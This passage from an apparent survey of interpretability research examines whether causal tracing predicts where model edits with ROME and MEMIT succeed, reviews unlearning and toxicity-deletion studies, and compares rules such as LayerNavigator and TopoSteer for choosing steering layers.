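*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which extended the approach to thousands of facts at once. Tracing GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, pointed to the MLPs in layers 3 to 8 (layers 4 to 9 in Hase and colleagues' numbering, which starts at 1). MEMIT finds the residual stream vector at layer 8 that would produce the new answer, then edits the six MLPs in order. The first supplies one-sixth of the required change, the second one-fifth of the remainder, and so on.

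According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main mathematical difference between ROME and MEMIT is that ROME forces the new key to produce exactly the new value, while MEMIT accepts a least-squares fit. The least-squares fit lets MEMIT solve for many facts together. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer in 96.7% of cases with MEMIT and 21.0% with ROME, which had to make its edits one after another. MEMIT's advantage in bulk editing doesn't show that the traced layers were the best ones to edit.

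Causal tracing thus guided the choice of module (an MLP), token (the subject's last) and layers (early to middle). Later users often keep these choices without doing their own tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgments, skipped causal tracing and applied ROME at a software toolkit's default layer.

### Tracing an individual fact does not predict the edit

If a fact's location determines where to edit it, edits at layer 6 should work best on facts that tracing locates near layer 6. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, taken from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true answer with a false one for the edit to insert. Tracing located many of these facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

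They applied ROME to each fact separately at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. Their main measure, the rewrite score, is the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before).

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5.

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits there tended to work slightly worse on facts with a larger tracing effect at that layer. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then pooled the layers and used regression to predict the rewrite score. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%.

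The conclusion held in further tests with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, a wider tracing window, and the tracing effect at the subject's last token instead of the highest effect at any token. It also held with a different localization method, which sets activations to zero and measures how much the answer's probability falls. For 74 facts, tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, which should have made these facts the easiest to target, but tracing still added only 0.2 points to the variance explained.

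Inserting a false answer may be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues defined four more editing problems, some closer to what tracing does. They tried ROME, MEMIT, one-layer fine-tuning, and five-layer fine-tuning on each problem. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column gives the largest gain in explained variance, among the four methods, from adding the tracing effect to a regression that already includes the layer.

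| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Largest gain from tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Answer "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Give the answer that the model gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | Answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

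Fact Forcing has little practical use, but its set-up is almost identical to that of causal tracing. Even so, tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variance in Fact Forcing. The result for erasure is more surprising, because one would expect a fact's location to matter most when deleting it.

### One layer accounts for almost all of the 0.947

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so scores differed very little among the other layers, even though the figure of 0.947 suggests that the choice of layer is almost all that matters.

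Differences among the layers before the last explain very little of the variance in rewrite scores. Hase and colleagues report that predicting the scores from the layer alone gave an R² of 0.947 and a root-mean-square error of 0.073, so the total variance was about 0.073² / 0.053, or 0.10. The average scores at all layers but the last lie between 0.96 and 1, so the variance among those averages can't exceed 0.02², or 0.0004, which is 0.4% of the total. Therefore, of the 94.7% of the variance that the layer explains, at least 94.3 percentage points come from the difference between layer 28, the last, and all the others.

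The model's architecture alone explains why edits at layer 28 fail. ROME writes the new value at the subject's last token, and only attention can carry it from there to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. Layer 28 contains the last MLP, and no attention module comes after it. The regression mostly reflects this fact and is almost no help in choosing among the layers where editing is possible.

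At layer 6 the average rewrite score was 99%, partly because the researchers had tuned the editing methods for high scores. Since nearly every edit succeeded, neither causal tracing nor any other measurement could have predicted much about which ones would.

The other scores leave more room. The paraphrase score repeats the test with reworded prompts. The neighborhood score checks that answers about similar subjects stay the same, for example that an edit about Paris doesn't move Marseille. For ROME inserting false answers, the shares of variance explained were:

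| Score | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| Paraphrase | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| Neighborhood | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Average of the three | 62.0% | 0.3% | 62.9% |

The choice of layer explains just over a quarter of the variance in paraphrase scores, and some of that may again come from layer 28. It explains almost none of the variance in neighborhood scores, which measure collateral damage. Hase and colleagues also measured damage to the model's knowledge of the subject, by checking how well the edited model predicted descriptions of the subject that the original model had written. Editing later layers generally did less of this damage, the reverse of the trend in most other scores. Including this measure moved the best layers overall somewhat toward the middle.

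Tracing is still a poor predictor even where the scores have room to vary, adding 2.4 points for paraphrases and less than half a point for neighbors. The negative result about tracing therefore doesn't depend on the last layer or on the ceiling effect. But the 0.947 figure greatly overstates the evidence that the layer matters.

### Why an edit can work where the fact is not stored

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose the MLPs in layers 5 to 9 each add 1 to the score for "Seattle", for a total of 5. An edit at layer 12 that adds 8 to the score for "Paris" will change the answer, even though layer 12 played no part in recalling the city. ROME is well suited to making such edits because it searches for a value at the chosen layer that produces the new answer. The edits to random attention heads that steered a model toward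 truthful answers had the same advantage, because training fitted each edit to its set of heads.

They state the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They didn't test it directly, and they see a problem with it. Later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones, so where information enters the residual stream should matter.

The hypothesis is close to an earlier conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If that is true, tracing a fact to layer 7 gives no reason to edit layer 7 instead of layer 10, and the lack of a correlation among the middle layers is expected. The conjecture doesn't explain why edits at layer 1 or layer 25 succeed.

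Meng and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues (2021) as showing that reordering layers has little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite the same work as showing that it does great damage. Lad and colleagues' experiments suggest that the effect depends on which layers move, since models lost little accuracy when two neighboring middle layers swapped places but could lose a lot when the first layer moved. Even if a model tolerates a swap, that doesn't show it can store any fact at any layer.

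Hase and colleagues conclude that finding which activations carry the information when the model processes a prompt, as tracing does, is different from finding where a change to the weights can alter the answer. They still credit tracing with drawing attention to MLPs at the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

### Agreement on average is a different claim

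Newer evidence comes from masked diffusion language models, which fill in a row of blanks over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and in two ordinary models of matching size, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. In all four, tracing pointed to early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token.

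They also ran MEMIT on every block of four neighboring layers in the two diffusion models and compared the success rates with the tracing effects. The rank correlation across blocks was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, the tracing effect fell after the early-to-middle layers, but edits still worked well much deeper in the network. An unreliable trace is unlikely to explain this mismatch, because two other localization methods, one based on gradients and one that zeroes MLP outputs, each had a rank correlation of 0.98 with tracing in Dream.

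LLaDA's 0.98 seems to contradict the near-zero correlations in GPT-J, but the two figures measure different things. Park and Jo averaged the tracing effect at each layer over one set of facts, averaged editing success over another set, and compared the two curves. Hase and colleagues asked whether the trace of a particular fact predicts the edit of that same fact. An invented example with two facts shows how the answers can differ:

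| Invented example | Tracing effect, layer 5 | Tracing effect, layer 20 | Edit score, layer 5 | Edit score, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Fact B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

On average, the tracing effect is largest at layer 5, and editing also works best there. For fact B, though, the tracing effect is largest at layer 20, where the edit works much less well. At layer 5, the edit works better for the fact with the smaller tracing effect.

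The rank correlation of 0.98 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Neighboring blocks share three of their four layers, so there are far fewer independent comparisons than blocks. Also, two curves that decline with depth will have a high rank correlation even if they decline for different reasons.

ROME and MEMIT edit the same layers for every fact, so they use only the average trace. Hase and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that the default layers are bad, and ROME's 99% at layer 6 shows that they work. But an average trace can at best suggest a default, while a layer sweep can find one directly. The sweep can also be faster. On a single GPU, Hase and colleagues needed about eight hours to edit all 652 facts at eight layers with one method, and about twelve hours to trace them.

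Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by a sweep, because defaults from earlier work did not transfer reliably between the models. The best block was layers 1 to 4 in Llama 3, 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5, and 4 to 7 in both LLaDA and Dream. Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights, yet the two models' best blocks share only layer 7.

A stronger trace doesn't mean that a model is easier to edit. Restoring the activation with the largest effect brought back 65% to 86% of the lost probability in Llama 3, depending on the model's original confidence, but only 17% to 31% in LLaDA. Edits still succeeded for 91% of facts in LLaDA, compared with 99% in Llama 3. Tracing can also identify the wrong token to edit. In DiffuGPT, a smaller diffusion model, tracing effects were largest at the first token of the subject, but edits there succeeded in 62% of cases, compared with 91% at the last token.

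As with steering vectors, a poorly computed edit can make a good layer look like a bad place to intervene. MEMIT's success rate in LLaDA fell from 92% for one-token answers to 27% for four-token answers. MEMIT had computed the new value with the whole answer blank, but LLaDA fills in a long answer piece by piece. When Park and Jo also computed the value with parts of the answer filled in, success on four-token answers rose to 73% at the same layers. Extra optimization without this change reached only 39%.

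### Removing toxic answers

Facts about cities have a clear subject and a single correct answer, while toxicity has neither. Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, collected about 1,300 harmless-looking prompts that GPT-2 XL tends to continue with offensive text. For tracing, they treated the most toxic phrase in each prompt as the subject. The effects were largest in the first six layers for most prompts. They then used MEMIT to make the model respond with a polite refusal, and compared the traced layers with random ones:

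| Layers edited | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.2 |
| Several traced layers | 53.4% | 105.6 |
| Several random layers | 28.6% | 106.1 |
| Several random layers among the first 15 | 37.4% | 133.0 |

Editing random layers reduced toxicity by 34 points and editing traced layers reduced it by 9, at nearly the same perplexity. The comparison is less one-sided than it looks. Das and colleagues noticed that random edits sometimes made the text degenerate, and another model rated continuations after traced edits as more coherent. Gibberish is rarely toxic, so part of the reduction may come from damage to the model's writing. Perplexity can fail to reveal this damage because it measures how well the model predicts the dataset's text, not how well it writes. The paper averages its random single-layer results over five runs but reports no such averaging for edits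 to several layers, so one lucky choice of layers could have affected the multi-layer results.

Tracing looked more useful when Das and colleagues lowered the probability of the toxic response instead of replacing it. On about 100 prompts, making this edit at traced layers left 22.3% of continuations toxic, with a perplexity of 102.4. Making it at random layers among the first 15 left 19.4% toxic, with a perplexity of 125.9. Editing at traced layers therefore removed slightly less toxicity but did clearly less damage, as measured by perplexity. Neither choice is clearly better without a comparison at equal toxicity.

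### When the test is whether the knowledge is gone

Most of the tests so far check whether the model changes its answer to the same question, perhaps reworded. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that location matters more when the knowledge must stay removed under other kinds of questioning, and that causal tracing targets the wrong components. They accept Hase and colleagues' doubts about tracing but reject the broader conclusion that localization doesn't help editing.

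The argument divides recall into two stages. Lookup MLPs add a subject's properties to the residual stream, for instance that an athlete plays basketball. Extraction components, both attention heads and MLPs, then read the property and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing scores components by their effect on the final answer, so it can favor extraction components. Editing them may block the answer to one kind of prompt while leaving "basketball" recoverable from the residual stream in some other way.

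To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained linear probes at each layer to read the sport of 1,567 athletes from three sports. They selected the MLPs in the layers where probe accuracy rose steeply, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Because CounterFact's answers don't fall into a few classes, they used a different method for that dataset, corrupting single connections between components. They first identified the components that act directly on the answer, then the MLPs that influence the answer through those components.

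The researchers fine-tuned only the selected components and kept the number of trainable parameters the same whether they chose the components by tracing, by lookup or at random. In one task, the models had to forget which athletes play basketball. The first two columns below show how often the models still gave the true sport, so lower is better. The multiple-choice questions had four options.

| Components trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
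|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

The row for attribution patching, a fast gradient-based approximation of causal tracing, is the best evidence for the argument. Models edited at the components it selected never output "basketball" in response to the original prompt, yet they chose it in 76.7% of multiple-choice questions. The row for causal tracing is harder to interpret, because those models hadn't fully forgotten the sport even on the original prompt. Models edited at random components barely learned the task.

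Editing the lookup MLPs has a smaller advantage over training the whole model, 11.0% against 19.6%, along with 1.8 points more on MMLU. Training the whole model, which requires no localization, therefore gives most of the improvement over tracing. The advantage of lookup edits was larger when Guo and colleagues assigned new sports to selected athletes. Those edits carried over to multiple-choice questions better than the others by more than 40 percentage points. When they changed every athlete in one sport to golf, most choices of components performed about equally.

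These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Guo and colleagues also found little difference between localizations on the prompts used for training. Hase and colleagues judged erasure by the probability of the answer in the original sentence and in rewordings of it, so they would not have detected knowledge that appears only in another format.

The lookup layers are also close to MEMIT's defaults, since layers 2 to 8 of these models are early MLPs, much like layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. Using a new causal trace would often have led to different layers. In Gemma-7B, tracing mostly identified later MLPs, and it identified lookup MLPs mainly in Gemma-2-9B. For removing facts, early MLPs may therefore be a better default than layers chosen with a new trace, though this compares different models and editing methods.

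Guo and colleagues also tried to restore the forgotten knowledge by retraining edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then tested them on the other half. After edits at traced components, the models recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten answers, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. But models edited by training the whole network, all MLPs or random components resisted relearning almost as well as those with lookup edits. On CounterFact, no edited model recovered more than 7%. The relearning test is therefore stronger evidence against choosing components by tracing than for choosing the lookup stage.

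Probes gave similar results. They could still read the original sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy after edits at traced components, and were least accurate after lookup edits. For the sports facts, this test favors lookup edits because the researchers chose those layers based on what probes could read there, but the multiple-choice results don't have this problem.

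## Can the best steering layer be predicted without trying them all?

Guo and colleagues used probes to choose which MLPs to edit. Researchers have tried similar shortcuts for choosing a steering layer. Building a steering vector already requires running a few hundred examples through the model and recording their activations at every layer. If a score computed from those activations could identify the best layer, researchers wouldn't have to test steering at each one.

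The rules described here give one setting for all prompts. Some newer methods instead train a predictor to choose layers for each prompt. Researchers also use probes to select layers in image generators.

### Choosing layers where the two classes separate

The simplest rule is to train a linear probe at every layer and steer at the layer whose probe is most accurate. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) ranks layers by probe accuracy and steers the top K, where the user has to tune K. It reports that middle layers tend to work best, and many researchers would have chosen those layers without using probes.

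Vogels and colleagues use a threshold instead of a ranking. They sort prompts by whether the model naturally shows the behavior in response, and take the steering vector v from the difference between the two average activations. They then use v as a classifier, judging each example by how far its activation lies along v, and compute

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of examples of the behavior that the classifier finds, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of false alarms. Their method, In-Distribution Steering, intervenes at every layer where F1 exceeds 0.7.

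This threshold is low, because a classifier that labels every example as showing the behavior has an F1 of 0.67 when the two classes are equally common. Vogels and colleagues also compute F1 on the same examples that produced v, which inflates it. Suppose the activations were pure noise, with d numbers each and N examples per class. Each example shifts its own class's average toward itself, so the examples would lie on average √(d/2N) standard deviations on the correct side of the midpoint along v. With d = 4,096 and N = 100, that is 4.5 standard deviations, and F1 would be almost exactly 1 even though v carries no information. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer than 4,096 directions, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but a fair score needs examples that weren't used to compute v.

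In-Distribution Steering had higher average steering scores than fixed-strength vectors in all six models tested. Since the method also recalculates the strength at every token, these results don't show whether the threshold chose good layers.

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, combine two scores. The first, discriminability, is the share of the variation along v that comes from the difference between the two classes:

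D = vᵀS_b v / vᵀ(S_b + S_w)v.

The matrix S_b describes how far apart the two class averages are, and S_w describes how much examples vary within each class. D is near 1 if the classes form two tight, distant groups along v, and near 0 if they overlap almost completely.

The second score, consistency, uses matched pairs of examples. Let δᵢ be the activation with the wanted answer minus the activation with the unwanted answer for question i, so that v is the average of the δᵢ. Consistency is the average cosine similarity

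C = mean of cos(v, δᵢ),

which is high if every question's difference points in roughly the same direction. LayerNavigator adds the two scores and steers the layers with the highest D + C. It reuses the recorded activations, so it needs no extra data and almost no extra computing time.

### Measuring the spread of the differences

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, point out that neither D nor C measures how widely the differences δᵢ are spread. C uses only their directions, so it would stay the same if one difference became ten times as long. Their method treats the differences at a layer as a cloud of points and finds its minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of straight connections that joins all the points. The layer's score is the total length of the connections:

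score = Σ w(e), summed over the edges e of the tree.

Before taking differences, TopoSteer standardizes each number in the activations by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation over all examples at that layer. Otherwise, layers with larger activations would automatically have longer trees. TopoSteer uses the standardized activations only to choose the layer, and computes the vector it adds from the original activations.

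An invented example with three questions, and activations only one number wide, shows how separability and tree length can rank two layers in opposite orders:

| Invented example | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, wanted answer | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 4, 7 |
| Activations, unwanted answer | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Steering vector | 4 | 4 |
| Discriminability D | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Consistency C | 1 | 1 |
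| Tree length before standardizing | 2 | 6 |
| Tree length after standardizing | 0.96 | 2.27 |

The class averages are 4 and 0 at both layers, so each activation's class average is 2 away from the overall average. The squares of these distances add up to 24 over the six activations. The squared distances of the activations from their own class averages add up to 2 at layer 10 and 18 at layer 20, so D is 24/26 at layer 10 and 24/42 at layer 20. On a line, the spanning tree runs from the smallest difference to the largest, so its length is 5 − 3 = 2 at layer 10 and 7 − 1 = 6 at layer 20. LayerNavigator would select layer 10, and TopoSteer would select layer 20.

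Nguyen and colleagues prove the general version. If the class averages stay fixed and the variation around them grows by a factor σ, then D = B / (B + σ²W), where B and W are the between-class and within-class terms along v at σ = 1. D falls as σ rises, while the tree becomes σ times as long. In the example, B = 24, W = 2 and σ = 3.

The proof shows that the two rules can disagree, but not that the layer with the longer tree is better to steer. In the example, one would expect layer 10, which has the shorter tree, to be better, because a vector of 4 is close to the difference for each question there. At layer 20, the same vector is four times the difference for one question and just over half the difference for another. Nguyen and colleagues argue that spread matters because steering averages these differences, which explains why spread might be relevant but not why more of it should help.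 In the Llama-8B example they plot, the cloud also grows with depth, so a long tree may partly just indicate a later layer.

A tree can also be long because the differences form two separate groups. Their average then points between the groups and may represent neither. To detect this, TopoSteer reports the longest edge's share of the total length. This check is necessary because, in the paper's simulations, the rule could rank a split set of differences above a coherent one when the classes were far apart.

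The question format can also affect these scores. The persona tasks that Nguyen and colleagues used have Yes or No answers. The wanted answer is Yes in half of the examples, so δᵢ includes the Yes activation minus the No activation in that half and the reverse in the other. These differences cancel in v, but they split the cloud into two groups of 350 and lower C wherever they are large compared with the part for the behavior. When the researchers removed the Yes-or-No direction from the activations in one task, TopoSteer's top five layers stayed the same. The ranking by discriminability was less stable across tasks.

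### How the rules performed

Nguyen and colleagues compared the rules on five models and six persona tasks, such as conscientiousness and self-improvement. For each task, they built the vectors and scored the layers using about 700 pairs, then tested on 100 other examples. All the rules used the same average-difference vectors at alpha = 1. The table shows the average probability, in percent, of the answer that matches the behavior when one layer is steered. The "unit length" column shows results for a variant of TopoSteer that scales every difference to length 1 before building the tree, so only directions matter.

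| Model | Unsteered | Random | D alone | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.73 | 70.46 | 72.79 | 73.79 | 72.79 | 72.79 |
| Llama-8B | 77.62 | 80.04 | 79.73 | 81.26 | 83.44 | 82.70 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.26 | 63.88 | 61.12 | 64.30 | 64.86 | 71.77 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.24 | 85.58 | 85.91 | 85.60 | 85.84 | 85.72 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.68 | 83.10 | 82.78 | 83.42 | 83.24 | 83.23 |
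| Average | 75.3 | 76.6 | 76.5 | 77.7 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The random choices came only from the middle third of each model, so they represent the usual advice to steer somewhere in the middle. Choosing a layer by discriminability alone did no better than these random choices on average, and did worse in three of the five models. In Qwen-3B, steering the layer with the highest discriminability scored three points lower than not steering. The average for discriminability may also be slightly too high, because the paper's per-task results for it in Llama-3B average about 70.7, not 72.79.

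LayerNavigator and TopoSteer beat random choice in all five models, but often by very little. All the scores for Qwen-7B, including the unsteered one, lie within 0.7 points of each other, so the choice of layer hardly mattered there. Differences below half a point are probably noise. For conscientiousness in Qwen-3B, two rules both selected layer 21, but their reported scores differed by 0.38 points (60.89 and 61.27). Each average in the table is based on only 600 test questions, so its standard error could be as high as about 2 points. The error in comparing the rules is likely to be smaller because they were all tested on the same questions.

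The paper reports that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in four, across the five models with one, two or three steered layers. This count matches the results of the unit-length variant, but also the results of taking the better of the two variants in each comparison. The main variant won seven comparisons, tied one and lost seven. The paper's discussion of the largest gains also mixes the variants, taking the Qwen-3B figures from the unit-length one and the one-layer gain in Llama-8B from the main one. Someone who has to choose a variant before seeing the test results can't count on getting the better one each time.

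The unit-length variant's lead comes almost entirely from Qwen-3B, where it selected the last of the 36 layers for all six tasks. Steering at the last layer can correct a general lean toward Yes or No, but it can't change how the model interprets a particular question. The 7.5-point improvement over the unsteered model may therefore be weak evidence about steering free text.

The Qwen-3B results also show that neighboring layers can differ sharply. Steering layer 22 lowered the score in all four tasks where one of the rules selected it, while steering layer 23 raised it in four of the five tasks where a rule or the random draw selected it. For self-improvement, the unsteered score was 62.6, compared with about 59 at layer 22 and 65 at layer 23. Discriminability ranked both layers among its top three in five of the six tasks, so a high ranking didn't distinguish the harmful layer from the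 helpful one. Alpha was fixed at 1, however, so the experiment can't show whether layer 22 would have worked at another strength.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured damage, using the perplexity of generated text. Perplexity barely changed in the Llama models. In Qwen-3B, average perplexity across the tasks rose from 4.8 without steering to 4.9 with random layers, 5.7 with either version of TopoSteer and 6.4 with LayerNavigator. So LayerNavigator beat random choice by 0.4 points in that model, but with much more damage. Steering one layer toward conscientiousness changed MMLU accuracy by no more than about half a point.

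### Why a readable layer may be hard to steer

A layer where probes work well can still be a poor place to steer, as the results for output language in Aya Expanse and sycophancy in Gemma showed.

The arithmetic of small pushes explains how this can happen. Write g for the gradient of the wanted answer's logit minus the unwanted answer's logit, with respect to the activation at the chosen layer. For a small push,

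gain ≈ alpha g · v.

Separability depends on the activations at that layer, while g depends on everything the network computes afterward. Suppose a layer's activations consist of two numbers and the two classes differ only in the first, so that v = (4, 0) and a probe can tell them apart perfectly. If later modules use only the second number for this answer, then g = (0, 1) and the gain, g · v, is 0. A noisier layer with v = (1, 1) and the same g would have a gain of 1 per unit of alpha, despite its lower probe accuracy.

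TopoSteer and LayerNavigator are both limited because they don't measure how later layers respond to steering. Replacing all the weights after a layer with random numbers would not change that layer's probe accuracy, D, C or tree length. These rules can therefore work only if, in trained models, the geometry of a layer's activations is associated with how later layers respond.

Separability is probably somewhat related to steering success in early layers. Where separability is low, subtracting averages gives mostly noise, which is a good reason to avoid those layers. In later layers, a behavior can remain easy to read after the modules that use it have run, so high separability doesn't guarantee that steering will work. Separability may therefore be better for ruling out early layers than for ranking the rest.

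The evidence isn't all negative. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Predictable Steering*, report that a separability index called d′ reliably identified the best layer for five multiple-choice behaviors in Gemma-2-9B-IT. In its usual form, d′ is the distance between the class averages along v divided by the typical standard deviation within a class. For two classes of equal size,

D = d′² / (d′² + 4).

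D rises whenever d′ does, so the two scores rank layers identically on the same activations. Essentially the same rule therefore picked the best layers in Gemma but harmful ones in Qwen-3B. Differences in the data, the activation scaling, or the models could explain the conflicting results. There is no obvious way to tell which case a new model resembles without steering at several of its layers.

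*The Geometric Canary* also finds that separability leaves much unexplained, though it compares whole embedding models (which turn text into vectors) rather than layers. It uses task labels to measure how stable the distances between examples are. After accounting for separability, this measure still had a correlation of 0.62 to 0.76 with how well a model could be steered. A version without labels had a correlation of only about 0.10 on real-world tasks. This is only indirect evidence that, when choosing a layer, the arrangement of individual examples may matter as well as the gap between the classes.

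### Finding where a prompt's influence ends

Heyman and Vandeputte studied what happens inside a model when an instruction in the prompt changes its behavior. They took responses that a model had written under an instruction, for example to be sycophantic, and ran them through the model with and without the instruction. The difference between the two runs in the residual stream at a given layer is the influence that the instruction has accumulated up to that layer.

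To isolate what a single layer adds, they computed that layer's output twice from the instructed run's activations, the second time replacing the activations of the instruction's own tokens with those from an uninstructed run:

local influence = ‖output with instruction − output without instruction‖.

A large value means that the layer is still bringing in information from the instruction. If later layers bring in little more, steering at this layer alone could in principle replace the instruction's whole effect. Steering at an earlier layer would have to make up for everything later layers would still have taken from the instruction.

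Heyman and Vandeputte compared this measure with the steering layers they had used for three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) in three models. In eight of the nine cases, the steering layer was either the last layer with high local influence or the one right after it. The accumulated influence also began to level off around that layer.

The match is less impressive than 8 out of 9 suggests. Heyman and Vandeputte took the steering layers for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B from the sweep in *Persona Vectors*, but they chose layer 16 themselves for Llama-3.2-3B, which the sweep didn't include. So only six cases compare the measure with a sweep, and it matched at least five of them. Those six aren't independent, because the sweep selected layer 16 for all three traits in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 for two of the three in Qwen2.5-7B, and the influence curves were very similar across traits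 within a model. The comparison also describes a pattern in plotted curves, without a numerical definition of "high" that someone could apply to a new model.

Still, the Qwen result suggests that the measure could improve on choosing a middle layer. It picked layer 20 of 28 (counting from 1), which is past the middle third and fits Raj's separate finding that this model is best steered later than the Llama models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it picked layer 16 of 32, which the usual advice would also have picked. A proper test would use the measure to choose layers in new models, then compare the steering results with those from random middle layers and a full sweep.

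### Is it worth avoiding the sweep?

The results from Nguyen and colleagues allow a rough comparison with a full sweep, although their table doesn't include one. On each task, the best layer overall would score at least as high as the best layer they tested. Averaged over the six tasks, this minimum is 84.5 for Llama-8B and 71.8 for Qwen-3B. These figures are slightly optimistic because they come from picking the best layer for each task by its score on the test questions themselves.

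In Llama-8B, the main version of TopoSteer scored at least 1.1 points below the best available layers, achieving up to 85% of the possible gain over the unsteered model. LayerNavigator scored at least 3.2 points below the best layers. On one task, alliance building, a random middle layer scored 89.4, higher than both TopoSteer (83.0) and LayerNavigator (81.7). In Qwen-3B, the main version of TopoSteer fell at least 6.9 points short and LayerNavigator at least 7.5, so both missed nearly all of the possible gain.

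Nguyen and colleagues also tried many other scores, distance measures and numbers of layers. When they picked the best combination for each model and task after seeing the results, it matched or beat LayerNavigator in 29 of 30 cases, by 4.0 points on average. No single score was best in every case. Better choices of layers therefore existed, but these results don't show that anyone could have identified them in advance.

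For Yes-or-No questions, a sweep is quick enough that saving time is a weak reason to accept a worse layer. Trying each of Qwen-3B's 36 layers on 200 prompts, plus one unsteered run per prompt, takes 7,400 short runs. In the paper's comparison, a method that tested every layer this way and then trained a predictor took 15.9 minutes for all six tasks, averaged over the five models, while TopoSteer took 8.4. The method that tested every layer scored 2.4 points higher on average, though it chose layers separately for each prompt.

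Testing free text takes much more work than testing Yes-or-No answers. The sweep in *Sweep Less, Steer More* required 3,520 responses per behavior, and another model had to rate them. A reliable rule would save much more work on free text, but the comparison of TopoSteer and LayerNavigator measured success only on Yes-or-No answers. The shortcut that *Sweep Less, Steer More* tried on free text worked for some behaviors and failed badly for others, such as hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B.

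A compromise is to use a rule to select a few candidate layers and steer only at those. This would take less compute than trying every layer and protect against some bad choices, provided that the researcher also tests the unsteered model. It can't find the best layer if the rule doesn't select it. In Qwen-3B, the three layers with the highest discriminability were always between 19 and 24, while the best result in every task came from layer 35.

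## Should every prompt be steered at the same layer, and at one layer or several?

A layer sweep finds the layer where steering works best on average, but a different layer may work better for an individual prompt. Some researchers therefore train a predictor that chooses a layer for each prompt. Others steer at several layers in the same run.

### A small model where the best layer depends on the input

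Gadgil and colleagues built a tiny model to show that the best layer can differ between inputs. It accepts four inputs, t₁ to t₄. Layer 1 turns the input into two numbers, and layer 2 passes them through a ReLU, which gives a pair (a, b). In simplified form, the score for the wanted behavior is

u = 2a + f(b) − 1.

The function f is 0 at b = 0, falls to −3 at b = 4, stays there until b = 12, then climbs to 0 at b = 16 and 3 at b = 20. Subtracting average activations gives a steering vector of (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2.

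| Input | After layer 1 | Score, unsteered | Score, layer 1 steered | Score, layer 2 steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | (1, −32) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| t₂ | (1, 16) | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| t₃ | (0, −8) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| t₄ | (0, 16) | −1 | −2 | 4 |

For t₁, the push at layer 1 makes a negative number more negative. The ReLU outputs 0 either way, so only the gain in a remains. The push at layer 2 raises b from 0 to 4, which is in the dip in f. For t₂, the push at layer 1 lowers b from 16 to 10, which is also in the dip, while the push at layer 2 raises b from 16 to 20, where f is high.

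A sweep would choose layer 2, because the average score is 2 there, compared with 0.5 at layer 1 and 0 without steering. But steering at layer 2 gives t₁ and t₃ lower scores than no steering does. Choosing the better layer for each input would raise the average to 3.5. The researchers designed the weights and the score to produce this result. If f were a straight line, one layer would be best for all four inputs. The example proves that the problem can occur, but finding out how often it does requires tests on real models.

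### The gain on real models

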